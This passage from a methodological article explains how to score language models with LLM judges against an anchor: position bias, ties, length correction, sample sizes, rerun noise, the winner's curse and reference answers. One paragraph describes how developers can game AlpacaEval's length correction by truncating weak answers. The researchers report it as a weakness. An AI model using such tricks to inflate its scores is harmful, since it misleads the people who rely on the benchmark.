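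*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of the bias for three judges that compared machine-written summaries in both orders. All three favoured the second position, but by very different amounts. Converted to the log-odds scale used above, the bias was about 0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (indistinguishable from zero), 1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the same two summaries were shown in both orders, Claude Haiku chose the second position both times in 794 cases and the first position both times in only one. GPT-4o-mini had leaned towards the first position in Mikhailov and colleagues' test, so the direction of its bias also changed between tasks.

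Zhang and colleagues suggest that combining judges lets their opposing biases cancel. These three judges are all biased in the same direction, so their biases can't cancel. A panel of judges needs the same protection against position bias as a single judge.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) provides weaker evidence. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks, in random order. When GPT-4o-mini judged, answer A won most of the trials on 21 tasks (72%), which Yagubyan interprets as a bias towards the first position. When GPT-4.1-mini judged, answer A won most of the trials on 17 tasks (59%), which could easily be chance. However, random ordering should cancel most of the position bias over 50 trials, and GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A. As Yagubyan acknowledges, the 72% could therefore reflect GPT-4o-mini's preference for its own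 writing. Its separate scores for the two sets of answers did not differ significantly, which is some evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Stronger models still show position bias when answers are very similar. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most stable judges changed about a quarter of their verdicts when the answers swapped places. This is close to a worst case, because most candidates differ from an anchor far more than these answers differed from each other.

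### Judging both orders

The most common remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. This doubles the number of judgements. It removes the advantage of either position but doesn't fully undo the effect of the bias.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, explain why. Let D be the chance that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the chance that it picks the second. When two answers are close in quality, averaging both orders shrinks the difference in their log-odds by a factor of about

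1 − D²

A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so only 36% of the difference remains. In most pairs, such a judge gives one verdict to each answer, which averages to a draw even when one answer is better.

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is to keep a record of the order and fit the bias along with the models' strengths. For a single candidate and anchor, the calculation is simple. If d is the candidate's log-odds of winning without bias and b is the bias towards the first place, then

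log-odds with the anchor first = d − b

log-odds with the candidate first = d + b

The average of the two is d, and half the difference between them is b. With only one order, the evaluator can't separate d from b. The table applies this to a candidate with a true win rate of 60%, assuming its chance of winning is the same on every prompt and there are enough prompts to ignore sampling error.

| Bias towards the first place | Anchor always first | Average of both win rates | After fitting the bias |
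|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 59.4% | 60% |
| 2.2 (first of two equal answers wins 90%) | 14.3% | 53.7% | 60% |
| 4.7 (as large as Claude Haiku 4.5's) | 1.3% | 50.4% | 60% |

Averaging is good enough when the bias is mild, but a strong bias can still put candidates in the wrong order. With a bias of 2.2, the steady candidate from the earlier example averages 50.7% and the uneven one 51.3%, although the steady one is better. This happens because the bias nearly erases the steady candidate's small advantage but not the uneven candidate's clear wins.

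Liu and colleagues checked their formula on 18 judges' comparisons of 45 models. They estimated each judge's bias on one set of questions, then used it to predict how much the judge's sensitivity to quality would appear to fall on another set if they ignored the order of the answers. For the 15 judges where they could calculate a ratio, the predictions closely matched the observed falls, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Averaging both orders typically preserved 93% of a judge's sensitivity, but only 54% for Llama 4 Scout.

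Adding a position term reduced log loss in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23% across four datasets with 65,208 judgements. On MT-Bench, it also moved GPT-4 ahead of Claude-v1, from second place to first among six models, as in the ranking from 1,689 human votes. Only two adjacent models swapped places, so the improvement in prediction is the stronger evidence.

Their full model, OSCAR, also estimates the effects of length and of a judge's preference for models in its own family. An evaluator with one judge and one anchor can start with the position term alone. The correction matters most when an evaluator combines several judges, because it prevents a position-biased judge from appearing unable to tell good answers from bad ones. It can't recover missing information, so if a judge picks the first answer almost every time, the corrected win rate depends on the few exceptions and has a large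 error.

### Ties and random order as alternatives

Zheng and colleagues use a stricter rule, which counts a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders and otherwise records a tie. If the judge gives only wins and losses, this produces the same win rate as averaging, because a win and a loss average to half a point. The rules differ when the judge declares a tie in one order and a win in the other, as it did for 16% of verdicts in Mikhailov and colleagues' test. Averaging then gives the candidate three-quarters of a point, while the stricter rule gives it half, so averaging keeps some evidence that the stricter rule discards. The stricter rule makes more sense when the evaluator wants to claim that one particular answer is better than another.

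A third option is to judge each pair once, in random order. This costs half as much and still puts the anchor first about half the time. For evenly matched answers and the same total number of judgements, random order increases the variance of the win rate by a factor of 1 / (1 − D²) compared with judging both orders. This calculation ignores differences between prompts. With a bias of 0.5, the increase is only about 6%, and the evaluator can spend the savings on judging twice as many prompts. With a bias of 2.2, the variance almost triples.

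An evaluator can avoid much of this extra noise by randomly choosing the order once for each prompt and using it for every candidate. All the candidates then have the same advantage or disadvantage on that prompt, and much of it cancels when the evaluator compares them. Putting the anchor first on exactly half the prompts also prevents an uneven split by chance.

Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 80 pairs, using the majority opinion of three people as the standard. Both approaches used six sets of scores per pair, either all in one random order or three in each order. Using both orders raised GPT-4's agreement with people from 60.9% to 62.5% and ChatGPT's from 55.6% to 58.7%. These gains amount to only one to three pairs, but ChatGPT, the judge with the stronger bias, gained more, as the variance calculation predicts.

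Judging both orders can also make a judge more consistent across several models. When Xu and colleagues switched from random order to judging both, GPT-4-Turbo gave 17% to 44% fewer non-transitive verdicts, depending on how close the three models were in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave slightly more, but this doesn't mean that averaging made its judgement worse. The order affected its verdicts on more than 96% of prompts, so its opposite preferences often averaged to nearly 50% and became ties, and the measure counts some combinations of ties as non-transitive.

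The remedy depends on the size of the bias, which an evaluator can measure during the ten-prompt pilot for choosing an anchor. Running that pilot in both orders takes 480 judgements instead of 240, and at two cents each the 480 cost about ten dollars. If the candidates' win rates barely change when the anchor switches places, one verdict per prompt in random order is enough. If they change by ten or twenty points, the evaluator should judge both orders and fit a position term. If the judge chooses the same place in most pairs, the evaluator should replace it, because no averaging rule can recover much from its verdicts.

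### Whether to allow ties

A position-biased judge that must name a winner will tend to break ties in favour of one position. Suppose a candidate is better than the anchor on 30% of prompts, worse on 20% and equally good on 50%. Its win rate should be 55%, counting each tie as half a win. If the judge gives every tie to the first answer, the win rate falls to 30% when the anchor is always first and rises to 80% when the candidate is. Averaging the two gives 55% again, but the average doesn't show how many prompts were ties.

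Zhang and colleagues prove this last point for forced choices in general. A win rate of 60% could come from a candidate that is better on 60% of prompts and worse on 40%, or from one that is better on 30%, worse on 20% and tied on the rest, if the judge splits the ties 60/40 in its favor. An evaluator who wants to know how often two models are equally good therefore has to allow ties.

Judges don't always use the tie option well. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, human annotators declared a tie in 14% of comparisons of overall quality, 72% for truthfulness and 95% for safety, where most answers were harmless. The judges declared far fewer ties. In 8.9% of comparisons, the five best judges all gave the same verdict and the annotator gave a different one. In more than half of these, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. Only one person labelled each pair, so some of these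 disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes. Still, the results suggest that a tie option matters more for narrow criteria than for overall quality.

When Xu and colleagues let their judge declare ties, its position bias and non-transitivity both increased. An evaluator should therefore test the tie option in the pilot rather than assume it helps.

Most evaluators count a tie as half a win, but a model can also treat it as a separate outcome. Ai and colleagues use an extension of the Bradley–Terry model from the 1970s that handles both ties and position. Let f be the strength of the first answer multiplied by e^δ, where δ is the bias towards the first place, and let s be the strength of the second. Strengths here are positive numbers, equivalent to e^(s_i) in the earlier formula. Then

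P(first wins) = f / (f + s + ν√(fs))

P(second wins) = s / (f + s + ν√(fs))

P(tie) = ν√(fs) / (f + s + ν√(fs))

The number ν controls how readily the judge declares a tie. If two answers are equally strong and both δ and ν are 0.5, the first answer wins 50% of the time, the second wins 30% of the time, and they tie 20% of the time.

Treating ties separately seems to matter much less than including the position term. In Liu and colleagues' tests of models without judge-specific sensitivities, treating ties separately reduced prediction error by less than 2% on each of the four datasets, while the position term reduced it by 14% to 23%. Counting each tie as half a win is therefore a reasonable default.

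### Five levels and extra weight for clear wins

A five-level scale records whether a win was slight or clear, so the evaluator must decide how much that difference should count. For example, one candidate might have six slight wins and four clear losses over ten prompts, while another has five slight wins and five slight losses. The first has the higher unweighted win rate, 60% to 50%. If a clear verdict counts three times as much as a slight one, the first candidate has 6 points for and 12 against, so its score falls to 33%, below the second candidate's unchanged 50%.

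Giving clear verdicts extra weight probably makes the score less sensitive to the order of the answers. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts were relatively stable when the two answers were swapped if its scores for them differed by at least three points, so swapping should change clear wins less often than slight ones. But the weighting also triples the error when a judge strongly prefers an answer for a bad reason, such as its length. The weighting suits tasks where a serious failure matters more than several small improvements, provided that the judge's clear verdicts usually agree with people's.

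The evaluator also needs a rule for combining five-level verdicts from the two orders. If a candidate has a clear win in one order and a slight loss in the other, the stricter tie rule gives it 50%. Counting the clear win as three wins and the slight loss as one loss gives it 75%. Averaging on the scale from −2 to 2 gives 0.5, halfway between a tie and a slight win. Evaluators with the same judge and verdicts can therefore publish different scores, and readers can compare them only if each benchmark states its rule.

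## Turning verdicts into scores, and how many prompts are needed

The evaluator then turns the judge's verdicts into scores. The table below gives the verdicts, from −2 to 2, for two models, P and Q, each compared with the same anchor on ten prompts.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Q | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

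P has five wins, two ties and three losses, so its win rate is (5 + 2 × 0.5) / 10, or 60%. Q has three wins, one tie and six losses, so its win rate is 35%.

### The Bradley–Terry model with a single anchor

Many benchmarks report Bradley–Terry strengths instead of win rates. With a single anchor, the two always put the candidates in the same order. Set the anchor's strength to zero, and let s be a candidate's strength and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) its chance of beating the anchor. If the candidate has w points from n prompts, counting ties as half, the fit looks for the s that maximises

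w ln p + (n − w) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to s is w − np, which is zero when p = w/n. The fitted chance of winning is therefore the win rate itself, and the strength is its log-odds:

s = ln(w / (n − w))

P's strength is ln(6 / 4), about 0.405, and Q's is ln(3.5 / 6.5), about −0.619. The model ranks candidates in the same order as their win rates, because a higher win rate always means higher log-odds and each strength depends only on that candidate's own results. The model becomes useful when candidates meet several opponents or when the evaluator adds a term for position. A candidate that wins on every prompt would get an infinite strength, so fitting software has to penalize extreme values.

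Ranking by win rate and ranking by a Bradley–Terry fit can differ only in where they place the anchor. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues rank by win rate, they score the anchor as 100% minus the candidates' average. Suppose three candidates have win rates of 55%, 20% and 15% against the anchor. Their average is 30%, so the anchor scores 70% and ranks first, although one candidate beats it. The Bradley–Terry fit puts the anchor at 50%, so it ranks second, which is more sensible.

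### AlpacaEval's length correction

A win rate also includes whatever the judge gives for length. Dubois and colleagues designed their correction for AlpacaEval to estimate what the win rate would be if the candidate's answers were as long as the anchor's. They fit a regression to the judge's preferences. For candidate m, anchor b and prompt x, it predicts

log-odds = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh((length_m − length_b) / σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

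The θ terms are overall strengths, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the middle term, σ is the standard deviation of the length difference across prompts, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference between these two models. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, making an already long answer longer adds little. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt for the anchor, and the ψ values let the effect of that difficulty vary between models. If the anchor is poor at coding, for example, most candidates will do better on coding prompts.

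To correct the score, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted chances of winning over all prompts. Suppose that on one prompt the candidate's answer is longer by one standard deviation, φ is 0.8 and the other two terms sum to −0.4. The log-odds are −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.21, which gives a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4, which gives a 40% chance.

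Dubois and colleagues estimate prompt difficulty from all the models together, then fit the remaining coefficients separately for each candidate, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the scores already on it. Before the correction, asking GPT-4 Turbo for shorter or longer answers changed its win rate against its own standard answers by about 41 points. After the correction, the win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

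A developer can exploit the correction by cutting weak answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the uncorrected score was 3.7% and the corrected score 25.9%. A weak penalty on large values of φ lowered the corrected score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected score.

In 2024 the length correction raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Those figures are dated, and they come from one judge and a pool that was easy to rank because it ranged from GPT-4 Turbo down to very weak models. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found that length still matters for newer models on AlpacaEval's prompts. Three judges all gave Qwen3-235B a higher raw win rate than Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were about 43% shorter. When Ayyagari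 kept only the prompts on which a model's answer was about as long as the anchor's, two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred Claude Opus 4.5.

The regression can also predict win rates against a different anchor. Once the length term is removed, the remaining terms describe each model separately, so subtracting one model's terms from another's gives a predicted win rate for any pair. Dubois and colleagues used this to predict the leaderboard for every possible anchor without new judgements. On any one prompt, the predicted order of the candidates is the same whatever the anchor, because a new anchor shifts all their log-odds equally. A new anchor can still reorder two candidates that are good at different things when results are averaged over prompts. The regression assumes that preferences on each prompt fit a single scale, so it can't predict changes of order that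 arise because a judge reacts differently to a new opponent. Detecting those changes requires new comparisons.

### The number of prompts needed to separate two models

P and Q received different verdicts on six of the ten prompts, with P doing better on four and Q on two. A sign test ignores the prompts with equal verdicts and measures how likely coin tosses would be to produce a split at least this uneven. Six prompts are too few to tell whether P is better than Q, so the evaluator should work out how many prompts are needed before running the benchmark.

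Let p be the share of informative prompts on which the better model does better. The usual approximation for the number of informative prompts is

N = (z_α × 0.5 + z_β × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

Here z_α is 1.645, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and z_β is 0.842, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a split of 55 to 45,

N = (0.8225 + 0.842 × 0.4975)² / 0.05² ≈ 1.541 / 0.0025 ≈ 616.4

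The evaluator therefore needs 617 informative prompts, the figure Don-Yehiya and colleagues report. They divide this figure by the anchor's informativeness to get the total number of prompts. Informativeness is 61% for o3 Mini, the most informative anchor, and about 45% for o3.

| Split on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini as anchor | Total with o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
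| 55 to 45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60 to 40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65 to 35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70 to 30 | 37 | 61 | 83 |

The second version of Arena-Hard has 750 prompts, too few to detect a 55-to-45 split with either anchor. But solving the formula for p shows that they are enough to detect a split of about 56 to 44 with o3 Mini and 57 to 43 with o3.

The true requirement is higher for two reasons. First, the test is one-sided, so it assumes the evaluator has named the expected winner in advance. If either model could turn out better, z_α rises to 1.96 and the totals for the 55-to-45 split rise to about 1,284 and 1,740. Second, the informativeness is an average over all pairs of models, and two closely matched models probably get the same verdict more often than two very different ones. For this reason, Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that their division is only an approximation.

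The verdict rule also affects how many prompts are needed. P and Q differ on prompts 4, 8 and 10 only in whether a win or loss was slight or clear. A win rate discards that distinction, so only three of the six informative prompts contribute to the gap between 60% and 35%. If the judge gives only wins and losses, an anchor can separate at most 121 of the 231 pairs (52%) among 22 models on any prompt. A sign test would then need at least 1,178 prompts.

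### Using the size of the difference

The sign test counts a lead of three levels on prompt 2 the same as a lead of one level on prompt 9. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives more weight to larger differences. In the version that Don-Yehiya and colleagues use, the evaluator ranks the prompts by the size of the difference between the two verdicts:

1. Prompts 1, 3, 5 and 7 show no difference. They take ranks 1 to 4 and count for neither model.
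2. Prompts 4, 8, 9 and 10 show a difference of one level. They share ranks 5 to 8, so each counts 6.5.
3. Prompts 2 and 6 show a difference of three levels. They share ranks 9 and 10, so each counts 9.5.

P's total is 2 × 9.5 + 2 × 6.5 = 32, and Q's is 2 × 6.5 = 13. P has 71% of the counted ranks, compared with 67% of the informative prompts, because its leads are larger.

No simple formula gives the sample size for this test, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated it by simulation, using their own verdicts. Combining each of their 22 anchors with every pair of other models gave 4,620 sets of differences, of which 143 had an effect of about 5%. In each trial, they picked one of those 143 sets at random, sampled N differences from it and ran the test. They raised N until the test detected the better model in 80% of trials, which took 930 prompts. The sign test would need 1,143 prompts at the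 54% informativeness of those sets.

The saving of about a fifth comes from the information in the margins, so it depends on the judge using the five levels consistently. Even with the saving, the 930 prompts needed are more than the benchmark contains.

### Running the same judge again

The calculation so far assumes that the judge's verdicts are fixed. But a hosted model can give different verdicts on identical input even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make it always choose the most probable next word.

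In October 2026, Yorke (2026, *Behind Aggregate Scores*) ran the same evaluation three times on Arena-Hard's 500 difficult prompts. GPT-4.1 compared fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini with those of the anchor, o3-mini, in both orders. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome (win, tie or loss) between any two runs.

The score hardly moved because the changes went both ways. Between the first two runs, the outcome shifted towards the candidate on 56 prompts and towards the anchor on 49. Most of these prompts were close contests. The outcome changed on 43% of the prompts that a separate run had scored as exact ties, but on only about 5% of those with the widest margins. Only 2% of prompts switched between a win and a loss.

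A small change in score can change a model's rank when many models have similar scores. When Yorke scored the three runs by Arena-Hard's own method and compared them with published results for 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th.

Yorke then changed the judge's instructions. The table compares two of the altered versions with the default.

| Instructions | Change in score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Outcomes that change on a rerun |
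|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | – | 21.2% |
| Put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Give the verdict without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | 5.6% |

Without reasoning, the judge was much more repeatable, largely because it declared ties on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% with reasoning. That doesn't make it a better judge, since a judge that always declared a tie would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Yorke had no human labels for the answers, so the experiment can't show which instructions gave more accurate verdicts.

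Ayyagari, a researcher at Google, found that verdicts changed less between runs in a larger experiment published in September 2026. Four judges each compared ten models with the anchor ten times, at temperature zero, on the first version of Arena-Hard, and three of them did the same on AlpacaEval. The chance that two runs disagreed on a verdict ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval. Haiku may be less consistent than this result suggests, because Ayyagari did not disable caching, which lets a provider reuse earlier outputs.

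Yorke's figure is higher partly because the two models were chosen to be almost equal, which produces many close contests. Each outcome also combined two verdicts, one per order, which gave it two chances to change. Yorke suggests that asking for reasoning may matter most, but Ayyagari's judges also wrote an explanation before each verdict, so that can't fully explain the difference.

### More prompts or more reruns

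With a fixed budget, an evaluator can judge the same prompts several times or judge more prompts once. For N prompts and R runs, the variance of a win rate is

(variance between prompts + rerun variance / R) / N

If a judge gives only wins and losses and a candidate's win rate is near 50%, the total variance of one verdict is about 0.25. The part that comes from rerunning the judge on the same prompt is half the chance that two runs disagree. At the 4.9% disagreement rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro in Ayyagari's Arena-Hard test, this rerun noise is about 0.025, a tenth of the total. Running the judge five times on each prompt therefore reduces the variance of the win rate by only about 8%, while using five times as many prompts reduces it by 80% for the same number of judgements.

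The judge's share is larger when the evaluator compares two similar candidates, because some of the variation between prompts cancels. Still, Ayyagari's results support the same conclusion. With Gemini as the judge, the data could not separate six of the nine pairs of neighbours on the Arena-Hard leaderboard, and that number did not change after averaging out the judge's noise. Across all the judges and both benchmarks, averaging resolved at most one more pair.

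Ayyagari tested each pair of models with a paired bootstrap. The evaluator draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps both models' results for each prompt together, and calculates the difference between their scores. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times and counts the models as tied if the leader stays ahead in fewer than 95% of the repetitions. Checking whether the models' separate intervals overlap would produce too many ties, because it ignores that both models answered the same prompts. Testing whether each model's win rate against the anchor differs from 50% would produce too few ties, because it doesn't compare the models with each other. Models that beat the anchor on 80% and 78% of prompts are both clearly better than the anchor, but the data may not show which of the two is better.

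Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns for every published score. That is good advice for anyone who uses individual verdicts, for example to label answers as good or bad. For a ranking, it makes more sense to rerun the judge on a sample of prompts to measure its noise and spend the rest of the budget on new prompts.

### Changing the judge

Replacing the judge changes the ranking much more than rerunning the same judge. On Arena-Hard, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave rankings with an average Kendall's tau of 0.96. Between Gemini and the Claude judges, tau was 0.87 for Haiku 4.5, 0.64 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.42 for Sonnet 4.6. A tau of 0.42 means that about 13 of the 45 pairs of models were in opposite orders. On AlpacaEval the judges agreed more closely, with taus from 0.87 to 0.96.

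The low Arena-Hard figures may exaggerate the disagreement. A limit on answer length cut off about 13% of the answers there, and judges may differ in how harshly they penalize unfinished answers. That difference could also explain why Gemini was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, though a preference for its own answers would have the same effect.

Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings expected from the developers' product tiers, model generations and public leaderboards. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge. The list is small and Ayyagari chose it, so these proportions are weak evidence about published comparisons in general. But using a second judge from another family exposes a kind of error that rerunning the first judge cannot.

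Yorke's results show why similar scores are weak evidence that two judges agree. In an earlier test in May 2026, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge moved the candidate's score by 0.2 points but changed the outcome on 38% of prompts.

### Why the top score is overstated

Random error also makes the top score on a leaderboard too high on average, even though each model's score is unbiased before ranking. The model in first place is there partly because it is good and partly because the sampled prompts happened to suit it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

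Suppose ten equally good models each have a true win rate of 50% against an anchor. With 750 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 52.8%. Since all ten models answer the same prompts, their errors are correlated. With a correlation of one half, the expected overestimate falls from 2.8 to 2.0 points. A developer who tests ten versions of one model and reports the best score will tend to overestimate its win rate for the same reason.

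Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate the excess by resampling in *SOTA or Luck?*. From N prompts they draw a smaller number m, rank the models again, and measure how far the new leader's score on the drawn prompts exceeds its score on the full set. They average this over thousands of draws and multiply by √(m/N), because smaller samples are noisier. Drawing fewer prompts matters when the leading models are nearly equal. In a full-sized resample, the chance gaps between their original scores would be as large as the noise from resampling, so the procedure would count some of that luck as ability.

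On AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts and 208 models, the correction lowers the leader's score from 77.83% to 77.29%. This excess is much larger on small benchmarks. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50 tasks, the top score falls from 86.8% to 82.9%, and the data can't separate the leader from 18 other models. Halving the expected excess takes about four times as many prompts.

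To check the method, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the leading model's score was too high by an average of 2.4 points before the correction, and the average error after it was 0.7 points. The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of prompts. An evaluator who can get fresh prompts can more simply run the leading model on them and report that score.

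### Correcting a judge with past human votes

More prompts and reruns don't bring a judge's ranking closer to what people prefer. The correction that Zhou and Zhang propose for new models without human votes assumes that a judge's log-odds of preferring answer i to answer j are

c × (θ_i − θ_j) + h

The θ values are the models' strengths according to people. The number c measures how strongly the judge responds to differences that people care about, and h is the judge's bias from visible features of the two answers, such as length and formatting. The evaluator first estimates the strengths of the old models from human votes, then estimates c and h from the judge's past verdicts.

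Suppose a new model beats an old one in 70% of the judge's comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.847. If the judge's bias accounts for 0.6 of that and c is 0.5, the difference in the models' strength as judged by people is (0.847 − 0.6) / 0.5, or about 0.49. People would then prefer the new model about 62% of the time.

This works only if the judge treats the new model as it treated the old ones. If the new model writes in a style that none of them used, the past data can't show how much that style sways the judge. The human votes also limit the precision, because adding more judge comparisons doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the old models' strengths as estimated from those votes.

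### What to report

A reader who sees only a ranked list of win rates can't tell how much of it would survive another anchor, another judge or another set of prompts. A report on an anchor-based evaluation should therefore state:

- the anchor's exact version, the reason for choosing it, and where readers can find its answers
- whether the anchor came first, second or in random order, or whether the judge saw both orders, and how the win rates differed by position
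- the judge's version, settings and full prompt, the verdicts it could give, the value of a tie, any extra weight for clear wins, and any correction for length
- the anchor's informativeness with that judge, along with the number of prompts
- intervals for the differences between neighbouring models, calculated from paired results, with a shared rank for models that the data can't separate
- the number of reruns, how far the scores moved between them, what share of individual verdicts changed, and how the ranking changed with a judge from another family

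Publishing the table of individual verdicts as well costs almost nothing, and it lets readers recalculate the scores under a different rule.

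## Giving the judge a reference answer to work from

A judge that compares candidates with an anchor still has to work out what a good answer would contain, because the anchor may be mediocre. A reference answer reduces that work. For example, a judge marking a sum only has to check whether the candidate's total matches the reference, instead of doing the sum itself. A reference can also supply a fact the judge doesn't know, or keep the judge from adopting a mistake in the answer it is marking, which can happen even when the judge could have solved the problem itself.

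### Ten mathematics questions

GPT-4's failure on the bookstore question was of this second kind, and Zheng and colleagues tested two remedies. They had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten math questions, with each pair shown in both orders, for a total of 20 verdicts. A verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

| GPT-4's task | Failures |
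|---|---|
| Compare the two answers | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the question first, then compare, all in one prompt | 6 of 20 |
| Compare the answers with a reference answer | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 had written the reference answer itself, in a separate call that contained only the question, so the improvement did not come from outside knowledge. In the second condition, GPT-4 wrote its solution with the two answers already in the prompt, and it often repeated their mistakes. The difference between 14 failures and 3 is too large to be chance, but the difference between 6 and 3 could be. Arena-Hard's judge also writes its own solution with both answers in view, so it is closer to the second condition than to the third.

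*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in newer models. Eleven judges, including Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoned step by step and then marked answers from three weaker models as correct or incorrect. Averaged over seven datasets, the share of answers each judge marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the true share. On the academic questions of MMLU-Pro, even Llama 3.1 405B often accepted wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly.

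### Eleven judges and five datasets

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested reference answers on a wider range of tasks, most of which have no single correct answer. Their main judges were eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge read an instruction and two answers and picked the better one, and its accuracy is the share of picks that match the human label. The 1,385 pairs come from five datasets:

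- LLMBar-Natural: 100 pairs with an objective difference in quality
- LLMBar-Adversarial: the 319 pairs that Jeong and colleagues also used, in which the worse answer looks better
- MT-Bench: 200 pairs labelled by experts
- InstruSum: 411 pairs of summaries, each written to a specific instruction
- HREF: 355 pairs on classification, extraction, rewriting, text generation and questions about a given text

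The judges evaluated each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. GPT-4o, which was more capable than any of the eleven judges, wrote the reference answers.

The researchers wrote two prompts that give the judge a reference. RefEval describes the reference as an effective and factually correct answer. It tells the judge to check the candidates' facts against the reference, work out what makes the reference a good response, compare how closely each candidate matches it, and mark down content that goes beyond it. RefMatch tells the judge to act as a matcher and "determine which output demonstrates closer similarity to the reference". The judge must first identify which aspects of the reference are essential to the instruction, and must ignore shared words or formatting if the candidate doesn't do what the instruction asks.

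### How much of the gain comes from the prompt

RefEval reached an average accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 72.3% for an older prompt from LLMBar's developers that doesn't use a reference. The 6.8-point gain reflects both the new prompt and the reference answer. The table separates the two effects by showing three families of prompts with and without GPT-4o's reference.

| Prompt | Without reference | With reference |
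|---|---|---|
| LLMBar's | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| HREF's | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Shi and colleagues' | 73.7% | 79.1% (RefEval), 77.7% (RefMatch) |

The new prompt without a reference accounts for 1.4 of the 6.8 points. The other 5.4 come from adding the reference together with instructions for using it. Accuracy rises by only 1.7 points with LLMBar's prompt, which labels the reference as the output of a strong AI assistant but doesn't explain how to use it.

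It isn't clear which instructions matter. HREF's prompt also has the judge compare the candidates with the reference on accuracy, naturalness and other qualities, but it gained only 2.3 points. A variant of RefEval that used LLMBar's rules reached 75.2% with the same references. RefEval's emphasis on close matching and on leaving out extra content may explain the difference, but Shi and colleagues did not remove its lines one at a time.

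The size of the gain is also slightly uncertain. The accuracies Shi and colleagues report for the individual judges average 75.8% without a reference and 80.0% with RefEval, which would make the gain from the reference 4.2 points instead of 5.4.

Among the prompts that don't need a reference, PREPAIR did best on the adversarial pairs, so it is the baseline to compare with judging from a reference. In PREPAIR, the judge analyses each answer separately before comparing them.

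| Dataset | Best prompt without a reference | RefEval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HREF | 77.3% (HREF's) | 82.7% | 5.4 |
| InstruSum | 71.0% (Shi and colleagues') | 74.5% | 3.5 |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 71.5% (PREPAIR) | 74.9% | 3.4 |
| LLMBar-Natural | 84.1% (HREF's) | 86.8% | 2.7 |
| MT-Bench | 76.5% (HREF's) | 76.7% | 0.2 |

This comparison is a little unfair to RefEval, because it uses the best of several rivals, chosen after the results were known. The reference still helps on four of the five datasets. On MT-Bench, the dataset closest to ordinary chatbot use, it adds almost nothing. RefEval scores 5.8 points higher there than the same researchers' prompt without a reference, but mostly because that prompt did badly, at 70.9%. The prompt specifies brief answers without explanations, which may not be what MT-Bench's human experts preferred.

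### Weak and strong judges

Weak judges gain the most, as the results for seven of the eleven show.

| Judge | LLMBar's prompt | New prompt, no reference | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
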